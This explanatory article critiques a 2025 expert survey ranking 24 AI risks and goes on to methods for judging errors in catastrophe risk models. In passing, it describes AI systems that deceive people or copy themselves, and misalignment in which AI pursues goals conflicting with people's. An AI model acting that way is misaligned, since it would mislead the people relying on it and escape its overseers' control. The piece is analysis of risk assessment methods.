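The researchers invited people from a database of conference attendees, published authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also recruited through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. Of the 826 people invited from the database or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. About 40% of the panel therefore seems to have come through the public form and professional networks, for which the response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the invitations.

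The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. About two thirds worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government, and nine at companies developing the most advanced AI. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the analysis. Two of the bank's staff joined the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

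Experts chose the risks they knew about and rated only those, an average of about eight each. As a result, 163 experts rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm.

The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Experts first gave ratings and could add reasons. In the later rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments from other experts. 214 people (79%) completed every round.

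### What counted as a catastrophe

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The researchers defined each level for ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
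| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

A risk could reach the top level through any one of the ten areas, so Hurricane Katrina would qualify on financial loss alone. Setting the thresholds at a million deaths and $100 billion equates one death with $100,000, a small fraction of the value safety regulators normally use. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across areas. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test with six experts. The change left no level for a loss of, say, $50 billion.

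Experts also disagreed about which losses to add together. Several put the threshold for catastrophe at $20 billion a year, apparently because they had spread $100 billion over five years. One of them thought that AI-assisted scams had already passed it. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, the loss would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole was better off. An expert who added up losses this way might put the chance of catastrophe near 100%, while one who pictured a single disaster might put it at 1%.

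It is also unclear how much of the predicted harm the experts attributed to AI. In a reply to Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post by one of the study's authors, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, the experts might be describing a world that is dangerous anyway and where AI is widely used. A government deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know how much harm AI adds, but the survey didn't ask for a baseline without AI.

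### Two versions of the next five years

Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures aimed at AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks. The researchers left the second description vague because they feared that details such as a share of GDP would anchor experts on numbers they couldn't interpret. The researchers accept that experts may have imagined very different policies.

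The first scenario, in which 18 risks exceed 10%, assumes that governments stopped adding measures in 2025. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, describes this scenario as "current trajectories", which makes it sound like a forecast. But governments were already adding measures. California enacted its frontier-AI law during the first round, and other states have followed.

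### The ranking

The researchers ranked the risks by mean severity, the average level weighted by the probabilities that experts gave. These were the top five:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
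| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, help design weapons or copy themselves. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. With mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

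Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order within the top five means little. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap. These intervals show how much the average might change if the researchers had surveyed other similar experts. They don't measure how far such experts might be from the truth.

The ranking also depends on the measure used. AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with people's, had about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. This was higher than the figure for false information, but misalignment was not among the top five risks by mean severity. Like the scores in a risk matrix, the five severity levels are only ranks, so averaging them can hide large differences in harm. A risk certain to cost $1 billion scores 4. A risk with a 20% chance of costing $1 trillion and an 80% chance of costing $10 million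 scores 3.4, although its expected loss is 200 times as large.

The averages also don't show how widely the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that opinions differed most about the chance of catastrophe. A few very high answers can pull an average far above the rest, as with SaferAI's cyber estimates, so the headline result doesn't mean that most experts put each of the 18 risks at 10% or more.

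In a separate question that did not use the severity scale, all 272 experts saw the full list and picked up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If each expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5% on average. Weapons and cyberattacks received about twice that share, but nearly three quarters of the experts did not pick it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question and twentieth by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities were in the top five on both, which makes them the best-supported entries on the list.

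### Do the probabilities fit together?

Imagine that each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then depend on how the risks are related:

all independent: 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = about 85%

all the same event: 10%

The actual estimates raise both figures. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 93% if all 24 risks are independent, using the five estimates in the table, 10% for each of another 13 risks and 5% for each of the remaining six. If the risks overlap completely, the chance is 21.5%, since it can't be lower than the chance of the most likely catastrophe.

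The experts probably had neither figure in mind. Nobody asked them for a total, and most rated only a minority of the risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) adds that nobody should combine the probabilities into a single figure. Yet University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) paraphrases co-author Michael Noetel as saying that the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. That is true as a lower limit but less than half the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

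The categories overlap, although the paper's supplement describes them as designed to be mutually exclusive. Suppose a company skips safety tests to beat a rival, regulators fail to stop it, and a terrorist uses its AI model to make a biological weapon. An expert could count this catastrophe under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The paper says that AI help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both of the last two.

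Experts dealt with this overlap in opposite ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low probability because other categories already covered the harms it might cause. Both approaches are reasonable, but a cause will rank much higher if raters take the first. If the 18 risks were six independent dangers with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 47%. If they were three, it would be 27%.

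### Biases in the answers

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI may be more likely to join a survey about its risks. Suppose half of the people invited would put a risk at 20% and half at 2%, for an average of 11%. If 30% of the first group reply but only 10% of the second, the overall response rate is 20%, the same as for the invitations the researchers could track. The average among those who reply is 15.5%.

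Selection can also distort the ranking of the risks because each had a different panel. If specialists in weapons are more pessimistic by temperament than specialists in discrimination, weapons will rank higher even if the two risks are equally large. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because every expert saw every risk. But its result still depends on who took part in the survey, and 44% of the experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities while 12.5% claimed it in environmental harm.

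As in any Delphi study, some experts may have moved towards the middle between rounds. Others may have left a poor estimate unchanged because the researchers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time. The researchers also used AI models to help summarise the comments, so a slanted summary could have influenced many experts at once. The published comments suggest that some experts did think again. One raised the vulnerability of schools from "minimally" to "highly" after reading other people's arguments, and several defended ratings that they knew were unpopular. The researchers do not report how far the severity estimates moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much of the final agreement came from persuasion rather than conformity.

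The answer format probably raised the lowest probabilities. Unsure people tend to spread their points across all the boxes, and an even split among five levels gives catastrophe 20%, close to the highest average in the study. If half a panel did this and the other half said 1%, the average would be 10.5%. Experts could enter fractions of a percent, and one gave two levels 0.1% each, but people tend to choose round numbers such as 1% or 5%. These habits may help explain why even the lowest-rated risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after mitigation. The highest-rated risks were at 12%, about two and a half times as high, although the true probabilities of such different risks could easily differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

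The researchers did not test the experts on questions with known answers, as some elicitations do, so they had no basis for giving more weight to those with better judgement. They acknowledge the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters. They argue that their averages were consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". But with that margin, the right figure for a risk rated at 20% could be 2%, which could move it from the top of the list to the bottom.

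Events up to September 2030 will not settle the matter either. The estimates imply a 7% chance of no catastrophe if the risks are independent and a 78.5% chance if they overlap completely. Since the estimates assume that nobody adds new safeguards, anyone defending them could always say that new safeguards had prevented a catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues answer that decisions have to be made with little data about a technology that changes quickly. They chose specialists because generalist forecasters may not know enough to distinguish 24 technical risks. They also value the written reasons, which show whether people disagree about facts or have understood a definition differently. The comments about the $20 billion threshold are an example, since readers could not have seen the confusion from the numbers alone. This is a good argument for collecting expert judgements, but it doesn't make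 the percentages accurate.

### Who is exposed and who should act

Experts also rated seven groups for vulnerability and responsibility on scales from 1 to 5. Vulnerability combined how much a group deals with AI and how badly a failure would hurt it. Responsibility combined a group's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm.

| Group | Typical vulnerability | Typical responsibility |
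|---|---|---|
| AI users | 4–5 | At most 3 |
| Other people affected by AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Not summarised | 4–5 |
| Providers of computing and data | 2 | Comparatively low |

Of 14 economic sectors, the experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. They gave low ratings to hotels and restaurants and to "other services", a category that includes charities and religious groups. One expert objected that charities hold data on some of the world's most vulnerable people, and cited a 2022 cyberattack on the Red Cross that exposed the records of more than 515,000 people.

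Experts agreed more about vulnerability than about catastrophe, especially for the groups in most danger. They reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly (50% in the supplement). This definition explains part of the gap, because a median of 5 already means that about half the experts or more answered 5, while a median of 3 is possible even if far fewer answered 3.

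The researchers conclude that the people who could prevent the harm have too little incentive to do so, because others will suffer most of it. They suggest changing this through regulation, liability and compulsory insurance. Their argument is plausible and doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. But few panel members worked for the developers or governments to which the panel assigned most responsibility. Responsibility is also partly a moral question, and one expert compared blaming regulators for AI risks to blaming judges for crimes. Saeri and colleagues recognise that more data wouldn't settle that disagreement about who is responsible.

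### From worry to spending

The researchers also use the 10% figure to argue for much stronger action. In the MIT Sloan announcement, co-author Neil Thompson says that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks of this size as intolerable. But safety limits in those industries apply to estimated accident rates, whereas the paper describes its figures as expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". If the experts meant a million deaths, Thompson's conclusion would probably hold even if the estimate were ten times too high, because few regulators would accept a 1% chance of that many deaths in five years. If they meant $100 billion in accumulated losses from fraud, the comparison with a reactor accident fails.

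Pragmatic mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by 58% for competitive dynamics but by only 39% for power centralisation. These figures do not show where money would do most good, because the experts had no list of measures or prices. One might have imagined a treaty between the United States and China, and another a voluntary code. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for the larger reductions, but their data cannot show which is right: those risks may be easier to treat, work on them may already be under way, or their estimates may have started higher and had further to fall.

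A funder could still use the list to decide which risks to examine first, as long as it treated small differences in rank as ties. The funder couldn't use the list to choose between safeguards, but Saeri and colleagues propose another Delphi study on how well specific measures would work.

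## When errors in a model change the order of priorities

A tenfold error could move a risk from the top of the 2026 expert ranking to the bottom, but elsewhere it might not change any decision. Five features help predict how large a risk model's errors will be and whether anyone will notice them.

### The ten cases compared

| Case | Loss history | Stability of the system | Coverage of scenarios | Treatment of dependence | Checks against outcomes |
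|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane models | A century of landfalls, plus claims | Steady physics, changing coast and climate | Wide for wind; missed some floods | One storm hits many buildings | Good for damage and common storms, none for the rarest |
| 1975 reactor study | Component records, no melted cores | Slow changes in design | Good for breakdowns, weak for fires and earthquakes | Included shared causes, with great uncertainty | Later core melts, too few for precision |
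| Cyber catastrophe scenarios | A few decades, many costs undisclosed | Attackers keep adapting | One story, or thousands of simulated events | Shared suppliers, where known | Only against far smaller failures |
| Bank contagion | Panics since 1873 | Debts and rules change | Unpaid debts, or falls in share prices | The main subject | Fair for rankings, poor for totals and timing |
| Undheim's cascades to 2075 | None for combined disasters | Fifty years of change | Five disasters and their combinations | Multipliers chosen by the author | None |
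| CyberCube's AI framework | Mostly losses at single companies | New AI models within months | Six event families | Names shared suppliers, calculates nothing | None |
| SaferAI's cyber models | Patchy crime figures | New AI models within months | Nine attacks | Each stage depends on the one before | None against losses |
| Loss-of-control estimates | None | Systems that don't exist yet | Some routes left out | Conditional steps, or assumed independence | None |
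| RAND and British assessments | Good for asteroids, little for AI | Differs by hazard | Six hazards; 95 acute risks | AI worsens other risks, by an unknown amount | Possible for some natural hazards, not for AI |
| Expert ranking of 24 AI risks | None used directly | A five-year forecast | Broad, with overlaps | No joint probabilities | None so far |

Only the hurricane, reactor and bank models have been seriously compared with real outcomes. For hurricanes and reactors, the evidence does not extend to the worst events.

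Most current AI risk models assume that their inputs are independent. This is a weakness, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Estimating every link would require data that nobody has, which is a reason to use fewer inputs.

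### A ranking that flips at one in a thousand

Suppose Risk A costs an expected $1 billion a year, and a long record supports that figure. Risk B has never happened but would cost $1 trillion, and experts put its yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. B's expected loss is therefore between $10 million and $10 billion a year, and it exceeds A's if B's probability is above 1 in 1,000.

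Two analysts who agree about that range can still rank the risks differently. Suppose both spread the probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, so that each of its three tenfold steps is equally likely. One analyst uses the median, about 1 in 3,200, which makes B's expected loss $320 million and puts A first. The other uses the average, about 1 in 700, which makes it $1.4 billion and puts B first. The average is the right choice, but it depends heavily on the top of the range. If the experts lowered the top from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, B's expected loss would fall to $0.8 billion and A would be first again.

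Suppose $100 million a year would either halve A or cut B by 5%. At 1 in 1,000, where the two risks are equal, the money saves $500 million if spent on A and $50 million if spent on B. Spending on B doesn't pay for itself until the probability passes 1 in 500, and it doesn't match spending on A until 1 in 100, the top of the range. The experts can therefore disagree by a factor of a thousand without affecting this decision. But if the same money could halve B, their disagreement would matter, because B would be the better choice above 1 in 1,000.

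### How heavy tails make averages unstable

Risk B has only one possible loss, but most disasters come in many sizes. Modellers often describe the large ones with a Pareto distribution, which has a minimum loss and an exponent:

chance that a loss exceeds x = (minimum loss ÷ x)^exponent

mean loss = minimum loss × exponent ÷ (exponent − 1)

The second formula works only when the exponent is above 1.

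| Exponent | How much rarer a loss ten times as large is | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 2 times the minimum |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3 times the minimum |
| 1.1 | 13 times | 11 times the minimum |
| 1 | 10 times | Infinite |

Real losses are finite because the world has only so much to lose. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept this but argue that distributions with an infinite mean sometimes fit the data better than the alternatives. Under such a distribution, the average of observed losses never settles, because sooner or later a record loss pushes it up again.

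Published exponents include about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. For banks' losses from fraud, errors and similar failures, a study of eight business lines found exponents between 0.7 and 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two significantly so. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* cautions that nobody can be sure any real data set comes from a distribution with an infinite mean.

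Capping the largest loss makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends largely on the cap. With a tail exponent of 0.7 and a minimum loss of $1 billion, the mean is $24 billion if the cap is $1 trillion and $103 billion if the cap is $100 trillion.

The exponent is also hard to measure. *Pareto models for risk management* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019) notes that real losses strictly follow the formula only above some threshold, which may be very high. A common technique, the Hill estimator, therefore uses only the largest losses, often the top 1% to 5%. Analysts try several thresholds and look for a range over which the estimate stays steady.

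Suppose 50 losses remain above the threshold and the estimated tail exponent is 1.3. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.94 to 1.66, so the mean loss could be anywhere from two and a half times the minimum to infinite. Two risks with exponents of 1.5 and 1.1 might look the same in records of this length. If each struck once every ten years on average, with a minimum loss of $1 billion, the first would cost an average of $300 million a year and the second $1.1 billion.

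Chen and Wang warn that familiar results can reverse when the mean is infinite. Insurers normally reduce their risk by taking small shares of many policies. But with an exponent of 0.7, an insurer that takes half of each of two independent risks is about 23% more likely to suffer a given extreme loss than one that takes all of one risk.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that heavy tails can arise from ignorance alone. Suppose an analyst knows that future economic growth follows a bell curve, which makes extremes very rare, but doesn't know how wide the curve is. A limited number of observations can't rule out a very wide curve, so she has to average over narrow and wide ones. The average has a heavy tail even though each curve has a thin tail.

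Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, then added people's aversion to ruin. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one. In his model, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and it rises faster than the probability of such poverty falls. People today should therefore give up an unlimited amount to guarantee a little more consumption in the future, however much data they have collected. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

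Weitzman, who did not think the infinity was the real problem, removed it by setting a floor on consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. The floor is about 1% of today's consumption if a life is worth 100 times a person's yearly consumption, and about 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times as much. The answer is then finite but depends on the floor, and nobody knows what price to put on the end of civilisation. Weitzman exempted risks that threaten only a small part of what a society owns, so a warehouse fire raises no such difficulty.

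William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that a heavy tail isn't enough for the theorem to hold. In Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a simplified version holds only if people's risk aversion, measured on a standard scale, is at least one more than the tail's exponent. Nordhaus estimated an exponent of 4.2 from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. That would require a risk aversion of at least 5.2, while Weitzman suggested 2 as a plausible value.

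This evidence is less reassuring for the worst disasters. For falls of more than 70%, his estimate drops to about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. Countries in his data could also trade with or get help from a world that was still functioning, which might not be possible after a global catastrophe. His simplified version of Weitzman's theorem uses the level of consumption, while the original uses its logarithm, so the data don't test the original directly.

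Nordhaus also argued that limits on the hazard can remove the heavy tail. He concluded from 400,000 years of ice-core records that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by no more than about 12 °C. Weitzman had already answered that the damage at such temperatures would still be almost unlimited for practical purposes. AI has no comparable record from which to set such a limit on the hazard.

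Nordhaus's most useful point for setting priorities is that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their enormous expected damage would not affect the choice between two defences against smaller ones. He suggests repeating an analysis with rarer and rarer events and checking whether the best policy changes. For example, a planner might forbid building within 100 metres of a fault after considering earthquakes expected once a century. If adding 1-in-1,000-year and 1-in-10,000-year earthquakes leaves the rule at 100 metres, the tail doesn't matter for this decision. If the distance keeps growing, the planner can't find a best rule by adding still rarer earthquakes.

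The estimated total loss from an open-ended catastrophe depends on where the modeller stops counting, as Weitzman argues, but Nordhaus is right that this cutoff may not affect which safeguard to choose.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Very low probabilities have a different problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

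(probability if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (probability if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the report contains a serious error, and the risk would then be 1 in 10,000, the sum is:

(0.000000001 × 0.99) + (0.0001 × 0.01) = about 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. If a second report put another catastrophe at one in a trillion, with the same chance of error and the same risk if wrong, that risk would also be about one in a million. The thousandfold difference between the two calculations is therefore not a good reason to rank one risk above the other.

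A 1% chance of serious error is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York that put the chance of one kind of planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. The analysis relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, which is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider had run for five years before two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but the episode shows that experts can miss a flaw for years.

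Some physicists have given much smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a small number on its own.

The correction also matters for reactors. The 1990 estimate for core damage from failures inside the Peach Bottom plant was one in 220,000 per reactor-year. If there were a 1% chance that the analysts had missed something important and the true rate was one in 2,200, the rate from the broadest count of melted cores worldwide, the estimate would double.

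The chance that a model is wrong matters much less for most published estimates of AI catastrophe, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* describes as "very far from tiny", than it does for tiny estimates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Carlsmith's argument for a 5% risk is badly flawed. If the risk in that case is 1%, the overall estimate falls to 4.6%. If it is 20%, the overall estimate rises to 6.5%.

The method's weakness is that someone must guess how large the risk is if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what that figure should be for the Large Hadron Collider. A second argument reduces the dependence on that guess, provided it could be right when the first is wrong. If each argument has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 0.5% chance of being false,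 that chance is at least 1 in 200.

### Do risk models agree on the order?

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who largely expected the field to need several risk models rather than one. They suggest that agreement between models on which safeguards work best may matter more than accurate estimates of total damage. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but still rank three safeguards in the same order. They did not test this idea on AI.

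Researchers have tested something similar on COVID-19. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 teams to compare four policies for workplaces in an American county of 100,000 people over six months in 2020. The teams used 17 epidemic models. After a first round, they saw each other's anonymous results, discussed them and revised their projections. The combined results were:

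| Policy for non-essential workplaces | Median infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | About 8,500 | 184 |
| Reopen when cases fall to 5% of their peak | About 16,000 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | About 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen at once | About 48,000 | 0 |

The teams' totals varied widely, but their rankings were generally consistent, and immediate reopening led to the most infections in every model. Studies of other diseases have found the same pattern. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* reports that projections of Ebola cases varied wildly, while estimates of how well different controls worked were often close.

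These results support the workshop's claim, with some qualifications. The order reversed when Shea and colleagues ranked the policies by days closed, so a county could not use the models to decide how to weigh health against business. Shea and colleagues also compared the projections with 84 real counties that had stayed closed, where the median number of deaths was 48, against a projection of 73. This is a reasonable check on the projected deaths under one policy, but it can't confirm the order of all four.

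The test was also fairly easy. The four policies differ mainly in how long workplaces stay closed, so almost any model in which closures reduce contact between people will rank them the same way. Shea and colleagues found the agreement surprising, given how little anyone then knew about the effect of closures. Still, comparing different kinds of measure, such as closures and masks, would have been a harder test. Safeguards against AI risks differ even more, and modellers have no theory of AI harm as well tested as the theory of how infections spread.

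Three risk models might put the yearly cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks at $1 billion, $5 billion and $20 billion. All three rank monitoring by AI developers above better company defences, because they estimate that monitoring would prevent 40% of the damage and better defences 20%. But they also all assume that attackers can't switch to AI models that nobody monitors. If attackers could switch, and monitoring prevented only 10% of the damage, company defences would rank first in all three. When that shared assumption is in dispute, the models' agreement is no evidence that monitoring is the better safeguard.

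Agreement among risk models is stronger evidence for a ranking when the models could have made different mistakes. Suppose each of three models has a 70% chance of ranking two safeguards correctly. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is 93%. If they always make the same mistakes, it remains 70%. Models that use the same test scores, the same catalogue of attacks or the same AI model to simulate experts are closer to the second case.

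Even a correct order of priorities can leave open the main decision of whether to fund a measure. Monitoring would save $0.4 billion a year in the first risk model and $8 billion in the third. It ranks above company defences in both, but if it cost $1 billion a year, it would be worth paying for only in the third.

Modellers could instead average the results. Weather forecasters do this by giving more weight to models that have predicted well, and Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI. However, AI risk models have no record of predictions from which to calculate the weights. Averaging can also distort estimates of extreme outcomes. Nordhaus criticised Weitzman for averaging the upper limits of 22 climate studies, because one study with very little data can have an enormous upper limit and pull up the average. He recommended combining the full distributions first, then taking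 the upper limit of the combined distribution.

### Testing the parts

Sensitivity analysis means changing a risk model's inputs to see how its results change. For a ranking, the most useful version is to find the input value at which the order of priorities changes, such as the 1 in 1,000 in the example of Risks A and B. Experts can often say whether a probability is above or below such a value even when they can't estimate it precisely.

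Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. If they do, the risk model is at least internally consistent, but it may still be inaccurate because sensitivity analysis can only vary what the modeller has included. For example, a hurricane model that left out storm surge would have missed the flood in New Orleans, however much the modeller varied the wind speeds.

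Partial validation compares one piece of a risk model with real evidence. Developers already run trials that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers with a task, and modellers could compare the results with their experts' estimates before using those estimates in the risk model. If experts expected AI to raise the success rate from 20% to 50% and the trial found that it rose only to 25%, the modellers would know to correct the 50% estimate.

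As another partial check, Ord and colleagues suggest comparing a risk model's predictions of smaller, more common disasters, if it makes any, with the historical record. A poor match is strong evidence against the model, but a good match is weaker evidence in its favour because the largest disasters may have different causes.

A successful check can also go out of date. Jackson and colleagues propose a register of each risk model's assumptions, recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the modellers are in it. A more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption would prompt a review. Workshop participants generally preferred this to a fixed timetable alone, but they did not agree on how often reviews should happen.

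### Paying for better information

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Suppose the range for Risk B has narrowed to three equally likely probabilities: 1 in 20,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. A government has $100 million a year, enough for one safeguard. It can halve Risk A, which saves $500 million, or cut Risk B by 20%, which saves $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion, depending on which probability is correct. The safeguard for B saves $370 million on average, so without more information the government should choose the one for A.

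A study that found B's true probability would have a one-in-three chance of showing that B's safeguard saves $500 million a year more than A's, so the study would be worth up to $167 million a year. If B's safeguard removed only 5% of the risk, the study would be worth nothing, because A's safeguard would be the better choice at all three probabilities.

The government should therefore consider its uncertainty about the hazard and the safeguard together. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, a case study of Ebola, makes the same recommendation for epidemics, where officials may know too little about both the disease and the measures against it.

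The government would learn much less from waiting than from a study. Ten years without the disaster would lower the chance that B's probability is 1 in 200 only from 33% to 32%, and the government would still choose A's safeguard.

### Choosing without an agreed probability

Sometimes no study can settle the question in time. Analysts can then use robust decision making to look for an option that does reasonably well under many different assumptions, rather than the best option under one set of probabilities. They test each option in a wide range of cases, find the conditions where it does badly, and look for changes that would make it less vulnerable.

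Suppose the government has a third option, an emergency response team that would cut the losses from both A and B by 15%. Each option costs $100 million a year. The table shows the expected yearly savings in millions of dollars:

| Option | B is 1 in 20,000 | B is 1 in 2,000 | B is 1 in 200 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve A | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Cut B by 20% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 370 | 490 |
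| Cut both by 15% | 158 | 225 | 900 | 428 | 342 |

Regret is how much less an option saves than the best option in the same column. If B's probability is 1 in 200, for example, halving A has a regret of $500 million because it saves that much less than cutting B. The response team is never the best option, but its largest regret is smaller than that of either alternative. A government that trusted the three probabilities equally should halve A. One that didn't trust them might prefer the team and accept an average saving $72 million lower.

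A weakness of this method is that its result depends on which cases the analysts include. If they dropped the 1-in-200 case, halving A would be best in every column. If they added a case in which B happens once in 20 years, cutting B by 20% would have the smallest regret. Analysts still have to judge which probabilities are plausible, although they no longer have to agree on one.

Publishing the probability at which the best choice changes is often more useful. In this example, halving A is the best option if B's yearly probability is below about 1 in 430. Officials who disagree about whether it is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000 can then agree to halve A. Those who think it might be 1 in 200 know they have to defend the claim that it is above about 1 in 430.

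All these calculations assume that the response team works. If a disaster as large as B overwhelmed it, the team would save only $150 million a year, all of it from A, and halving A would be better in every column. Testing the team in an exercise might therefore help the government more than another estimate of B's probability.
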